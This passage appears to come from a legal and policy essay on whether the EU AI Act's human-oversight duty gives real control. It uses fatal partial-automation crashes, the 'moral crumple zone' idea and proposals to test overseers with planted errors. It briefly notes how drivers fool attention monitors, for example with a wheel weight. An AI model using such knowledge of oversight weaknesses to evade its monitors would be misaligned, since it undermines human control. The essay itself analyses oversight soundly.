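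A more basic objection is that people may be unable to provide the oversight the duty requires. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the duty relies on people overseeing algorithmic decisions effectively, although studies have found that they often do it badly. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, for example, overseers failed to prevent discrimination. If "effectively" is a real condition and nobody can meet it for a certain system, the provider may not lawfully sell that system in the EU. Regulators may hesitate to draw that conclusion about an already popular product, and the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives them a way to avoid it.

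Providers will often be the first to decide what the word means, because they assess their own compliance for most Annex III uses. *Trust and Transparency in AI* reports a concern in the research literature that the law leaves providers a lot of room for interpretation.

Article 9 offers a way to narrow that room. It requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and to make sure that the systems comply with the Act's requirements, including human oversight. A regulator could therefore reasonably expect a provider to plant known errors, give typical overseers a realistic workload and count how many errors they catch. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked in roughly this way. The Act doesn't set a pass mark, but a provider whose overseers missed as many as Anthropic's testers did would struggle to call the oversight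 effective.

Such a test might also push providers toward automated checks, since Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the same commands than people did. Article 14 allows a provider to build in such a classifier, but it can't replace the human overseer, because the Act requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system.

Without tests, a regulator would have to rely mainly on records made during use. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the Act's recording duty and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. An entry that records that a reviewer clicked "approve" at 10:42 doesn't show what the reviewer could see or understand. Ford's system, after all, had recorded the San Antonio driver as attentive.

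## Whether oversight rules give real control or only someone to blame

A person can stop a failing machine only with enough time, a noticeable sign that something is wrong, sustained attention, knowledge of what the machine can't do, and a working way to intervene. The table applies these conditions to seven fatal crashes. The times show how long an attentive driver had before full braking had to begin, and the last column gives the condition that failed first.

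| Crash | Enough time | Perceptible sign | Sustained attention | Knowledge of limits | Means to intervene | Failed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Yes (about 2.9 s) | Truck in view, no alert | No (inferred) | Probably | Yes | Attention |
| Tempe, 2018 | Probably (2.6 s) | Visibility disputed, alert far too late | No | Yes | Yes | Attention |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Yes (3.1 s) | Car left its lane, no alert | No | Probably | Yes | Attention |
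| Delray Beach, 2019 | Doubtful (about 1 s) | Truck in view, no alert | No (inferred) | Probably | Yes | Attention |
| Key Largo, 2019 | Yes (9.3 s) | End of road in view, alert too late | No | Partly | Yes | Attention |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Yes (2.9 to 9.8 s) | Stopped car in view, no collision warning | No | Partly | Yes | Attention |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Unclear (0.5 to 3.0 s) | Stopped cars possibly hidden until late | No (drunk, apparently holding a phone) | Unknown | Yes | Attention |

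In every crash, the driver's attention failed first, while the brake and steering wheel still worked. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly covers the conditions for oversight that were met in these crashes, such as a working way to intervene. Its closest provision to sustained attention concerns awareness of automation bias.

Some entries in the attention column are less certain than others. Camera or phone evidence shows what some of the drivers were doing, but in Williston and Delray Beach, the NTSB inferred that the driver was disengaged because he didn't respond to an obvious hazard. The Volvo experiments weaken that inference, since 28 percent of the drivers in them hit an obstacle they were looking at. Either man could have seen the truck and expected the car to brake, in which case the first failure was his misunderstanding of the system.

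The NTSB wrote in 2026 that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either Ford crash or in its earlier investigations of partial automation. The evidence does not establish this for the Philadelphia crash, because the same report says investigators could not determine how well the driver knew BlueCruise. A driver can also know the instructions and still misjudge when the system will fail. As the Board points out, people revise their understanding of a system as they use it, and after months of trips without problems they may come to believe it needs no help.

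### Uber's arrangements under Article 14

Although Article 14 would not have applied to Uber's test car, the company's arrangements are a useful test of the wording.

On a lenient reading, Uber satisfied most of paragraph 4. It had trained and tested its operators and given them a knob to disengage the system. According to the NTSB, Uber also required a break after at most 4.5 hours of continuous driving. It banned phones and dismissed or retrained all 18 operators it caught using one. Uber could also argue that Article 14 concerns design, and that no employer can control where someone looks every second.

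A strict reading starts from the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. Paragraph 2 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones, so it could hardly have called phone use unforeseeable. Yet it rarely reviewed the cabin video and had removed the second operator, so it did little to manage the complacency the job predictably produces.

Better discipline would not have fixed everything. Paragraph 4 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies. The software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg for more than four seconds, which was clearly an anomaly. But the operator's tablet showed the route and the car's movement, and apparently not the software's labels. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not when the software misclassified something. An operator who followed that instruction would have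 lost some of the time she needed.

The strict reading is better, because "effectively" would add almost nothing if a company could comply by ticking off the items in paragraph 4. It is also much easier to apply after a death than before one. A regulator who visited Tempe in February 2018 would have found a training course, a phone ban, a camera in every car and an operator with a performance award. To discover the problem, the regulator would have had to ask how often anyone watched the video, and Uber could not have documented an answer. Article 14 doesn't require a regulator to ask that, though Article 26 comes closer by requiring employers to give overseers the "necessary support".

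### Ford's undisclosed limit

Paragraph 4 also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's relevant limitations, and Ford's manual left out the 65 mph limit on slowing for stationary vehicles.

Ford could argue that drivers did not need to know exactly which obstacles the car would miss, because their task was to watch the road at all times. A full list of sensor limitations might also be so long that nobody would read it.

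But this limit applied at ordinary highway speeds, and the manual was too reassuring about automatic emergency braking. That gave drivers who believed the manual a reason to wait and see whether the car would brake.

Ford would probably have breached the duty, but complying with it might not have saved anyone. The NTSB pointed out the omission, but its recommendations to Ford all concern the car's design rather than the manual. It wrote that expecting drivers to understand such limits while weighing the risks of speeding "is not an effective safety strategy".

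An IIHS survey that the NTSB cites supports this. Among owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers, the share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent, depending on the manufacturer, though none of the systems was self-driving. Differences in design, marketing and experience probably explain more of that gap than differences between manuals.

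### The moral crumple zone

If a company can comply with an oversight rule even when its overseers have little chance of success, the rule may mainly provide someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human who had little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it.

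One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, put the plane into a stall and never recovered. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused more on their errors than on how automation had reduced pilots' practice at manual flying. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured airspeed became very low and could start again when the pilots lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

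In an earlier paper with Tim Hwang, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), Elish traced the pattern to lawsuits over early autopilots. In a 1949 case about a mid-air collision, a US court held that a crew flying on autopilot still had to keep a constant lookout.

The idea fits some of the car crashes better than others. In Tempe, Uber's design left emergencies to an operator who had about a second at most to start braking. In Key Largo, George McGee had a clear view and more than nine seconds. But time alone doesn't determine whether the idea fits, since the Air France pilots had about four minutes and working controls and still did not understand what was happening to the plane.

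Marc Green, the human-error specialist who criticized the Tempe findings, suggests that investigators so often name the operator as the cause because the NTSB follows an old convention in aviation safety. The convention treats the event just before an accident as the probable cause and earlier events as contributing factors. He sees the same reasoning in the popular claim that human error causes 94 percent of road crashes. The figure comes from NHTSA, which counted crashes in which the driver had the last chance to prevent the collision and said the figure should not be read as assigning fault.

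An oversight duty deliberately makes a person the last safeguard. If investigators look for the last missed chance to prevent harm, it will nearly always be the overseer's, whatever the company did beforehand. However, the NTSB does not follow this approach strictly, since its probable cause for the Mountain View crash listed Autopilot's steering first.

### How people divide blame

Experiments suggest that the public may also blame a machine less when a human made a mistake too. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, had primary control, and another could intervene. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine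 less.

In most of the crashes above, the automation missed a hazard and the human did not correct it. Awad and colleagues warned that if juries set the standards for such cars, the law might not regulate their safety properly.

Liu and Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found a bias in the other direction. People judged the automation and its creators more harshly than a human who caused an equivalent crash. These results are compatible because people may find a machine's error less acceptable than a human's and still think that a person whose job was to catch it should have done so.

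Both papers relied on hypothetical crashes, while jurors in a real trial hear much more about warnings, lockouts and marketing. The Key Largo jury heard that the driver had admitted he wasn't looking, and it still assigned Tesla a third of the fault. The verdict shows that a jury can hold the company partly responsible, but it doesn't show whether a third was the right share.

### The case that oversight policies protect bad systems

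Oversight rules can do harm even when nobody blames the overseer. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies adopt flawed systems.

His evidence includes people who trusted algorithms too much and people who overrode them badly. London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and many made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

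Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human review is not genuine. This can lead reviewers to add errors. If a system is right in 98 of 100 cases and a reviewer feels obliged to override 10, at least 8 of the overrides will replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Ben Green argues that if a system needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

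He also argues that oversight lets institutions promote an algorithm's abilities, then point to human review when the algorithm is criticised. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as just a "second opinion" for human staff to review. Tesla's 2016 commercial and its defence in the Key Largo case contradicted each other in much the same way.

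Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators' sloppy work and said facial recognition had not failed, although he acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators should have checked the match more carefully, but with that error rate, the department also had to explain why it was using the system at all.

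Ben Green goes further and says that even effective oversight would help to legitimize unjust systems. His argument is persuasive for mass surveillance, where many critics would object to an accurate system too. It doesn't apply well to cars, because if drivers reliably caught Autopilot's errors, that would be a good reason to allow Autopilot. Some of his evidence on overrides is positive, including an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

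### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can influence the system in the ways that matter.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the system, its current state, the possible interventions and their consequences.
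- **Self-control:** the overseer can act autonomously and stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer is willing to make the effort.

The crash table covers the first three conditions but not intentions, which help separate two explanations of the Tempe crash. If Rafaela Vasquez's attention drifted after dozens of uneventful laps, she lacked self-control in this technical sense, and Uber could have helped with shorter shifts and a second operator. If she chose to watch a television show, the problem was her intentions, and regular video checks would have been the better remedy.

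Sterz and colleagues also relate their conditions to moral responsibility. It seems unfair to blame an overseer who, through no fault of their own, lacked the power or information to prevent harm. The case is different when someone fails to meet a condition because of their own earlier choice. The Philadelphia driver was too drunk to supervise the car, but few people would excuse her, because she chose to drink and drive. The same reasoning applies to companies. Uber had no attentive operator in the car that night partly because of decisions it made months earlier.

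The conditions are less useful to a regulator who has to decide how much of each is enough, which Sterz and colleagues acknowledge depends on the context. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds practical advice for designers and suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes fitting intentions more likely. That could help in an office, but watching a car drive the same 11-mile loop for the seventieth time seems hard to make satisfying.

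### Arguments for keeping the human responsible

Some critics understate how much control these people had. An attentive person would probably have had time to prevent five of the seven crashes in the table. That is seriously in doubt only for the crashes in Delray Beach and Philadelphia.

A company can't assume drivers will be attentive just because an attentive driver could have stopped. Suppose a fleet's automation misses 10,000 hazards a year and drivers catch 99.9 percent of them. The other ten lead to crashes. Each of those ten drivers could perhaps have looked up, and some may deserve punishment for not doing so. But the manufacturer could have predicted roughly how many crashes there would be, and it is much better placed than any driver to reduce the number of hazards the automation misses. So it makes sense to hold both responsible.

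Supporters of oversight duties can also argue that these duties deter carelessness. Deterrence seems to work best when consequences are quick and likely. Tesla drivers in the month-long study learned to respond before reminders escalated, although they learned to satisfy the sensor rather than to watch the road. Uber's threat of dismissal was probably a weaker deterrent because the company rarely checked. Prosecution is even more remote because it might come years after a crash, and it can't deter a driver who believes he is paying attention.

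Companies shared the blame in these cases. The NTSB also faulted Uber and Tesla, and a jury ordered Tesla to pay damages. But prosecutors charged the operator in Tempe and the driver in Philadelphia, while Uber faced no charges and Ford received recommendations. The idea of a moral crumple zone therefore fits the criminal cases better than the civil ones.

Finally, a list of fatal crashes leaves out successful interventions. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death. In one of the fleet's earlier crashes, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control and steered away but hit a parked car. Without the parked car, the intervention would not have appeared among the crashes.

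Uber had a way to count its operators' successful interventions. After an operator took over, the tablet displayed one icon for a potentially hazardous situation and another for a non-hazardous takeover, usually prompted by the car behaving oddly. A company could check such records against video to estimate how many hazards its operators caught for each one they missed. If companies that rely on human supervision published these figures, regulators would have better evidence than crash reports alone.

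### How far the comparison with offices holds

A person reviewing loan or hiring decisions usually has minutes to act, whereas a driver may have only seconds. The reviewer's first obstacle is most likely to be noticing the error, because an unfair rejection may look exactly like a fair one, while anyone who sees a truck across the road can recognize the danger.

Reviewers also get less feedback than drivers. A driver who fails to notice a truck finds out immediately. If a bank rejects someone who would have repaid a loan, there is no repayment to observe, so neither the reviewer nor the bank learns of the mistake. A camera that tracks the reviewer's eyes wouldn't help much, because the reviewer could read every word of the file and still have no way to tell whether the rejection was a mistake.

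The crashes are therefore good evidence that people may stop checking a machine that usually works, but weak evidence of how many errors an alert reviewer would find. The most relevant criticism of oversight also differs between the two settings. After a death on the road, people look for someone responsible, so Elish's concern about misplaced blame is central. A rejected applicant may never learn that anything went wrong, so there may be nobody to blame, and Ben Green's concern about false reassurance matters more. As in Detroit, misplaced blame can become an issue in office work too, once a mistake comes to light.

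### Requiring proof that oversight works

Ben Green proposes that government agencies should have to justify using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions before they adopt it, and show that people can oversee it and that it improves decisions. Developers would run experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and agencies would keep monitoring the results after adoption. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. When he wrote, he found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment.

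This kind of test is practical for many office systems. Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that reviewers catch at least 90 percent of errors. If they catch every planted error, 29 errors are enough, because reviewers with a catch rate below 90 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score:

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

The test needs at least 29 planted errors, or 46 if the reviewers miss one. If only 1 percent of files contain an error, 29 errors require 2,900 files. At 2.4 minutes per file, reviewing them takes 116 hours, or about a day and a half for each of ten reviewers.

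People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as they did with hazards in the dashcam experiments, so a company that saved time by putting errors in half of the files would probably get an overly optimistic result. An independent body should set the error rate and choose the errors, because a company would have an incentive to make them common and easy to spot.

Driving is harder to test. Researchers can stage failures on a track, but not safely on a public road, and a short test can't reproduce months of habit. Vasquez had passed Uber's training tests, and she might well have passed a one-day test of supervision. An external review that Uber commissioned after the crash recommended periodic, unannounced checks on operators. These would probably have been more useful than a harder exam at the start.

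Car-safety organizations already test some of the equipment. IIHS checks whether drivers can fool a monitoring system by attaching a weight to the steering wheel, and whether the system detects physical distraction, with a rectangular object standing in for a phone. But these tests don't measure how many hazards ordinary drivers catch. BlueCruise rated well despite the weaknesses that the two fatal crashes exposed, and IIHS and Consumer Reports disagreed about some of the same cars.

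Requiring proof that human oversight works could keep useful systems out of use. If an AI system with mediocre oversight still makes fewer serious mistakes than the process it would replace, blocking it leaves people worse off. A regulator should therefore compare the combined performance of the human and the machine to that of the existing process, rather than demand for its own sake that the human catch a high share of the machine's errors. Ben Green's requirement that the algorithm improve decisions allows for this comparison. He would put the burden of proof on the agency, which seems right given how often oversight has failed in experiments.

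Test results could also help decide who deserves blame. Ben Green argues that leaders who adopt a flawed system without evidence that staff can oversee it should not be able to blame those staff for failing, though he would not make operators completely immune. If 40 percent of trained overseers miss a planted error under normal working conditions, a prosecutor would struggle to show that a defendant who missed the same error had grossly deviated from reasonable conduct. The prosecutor's case would be much stronger if only 1 percent missed it.
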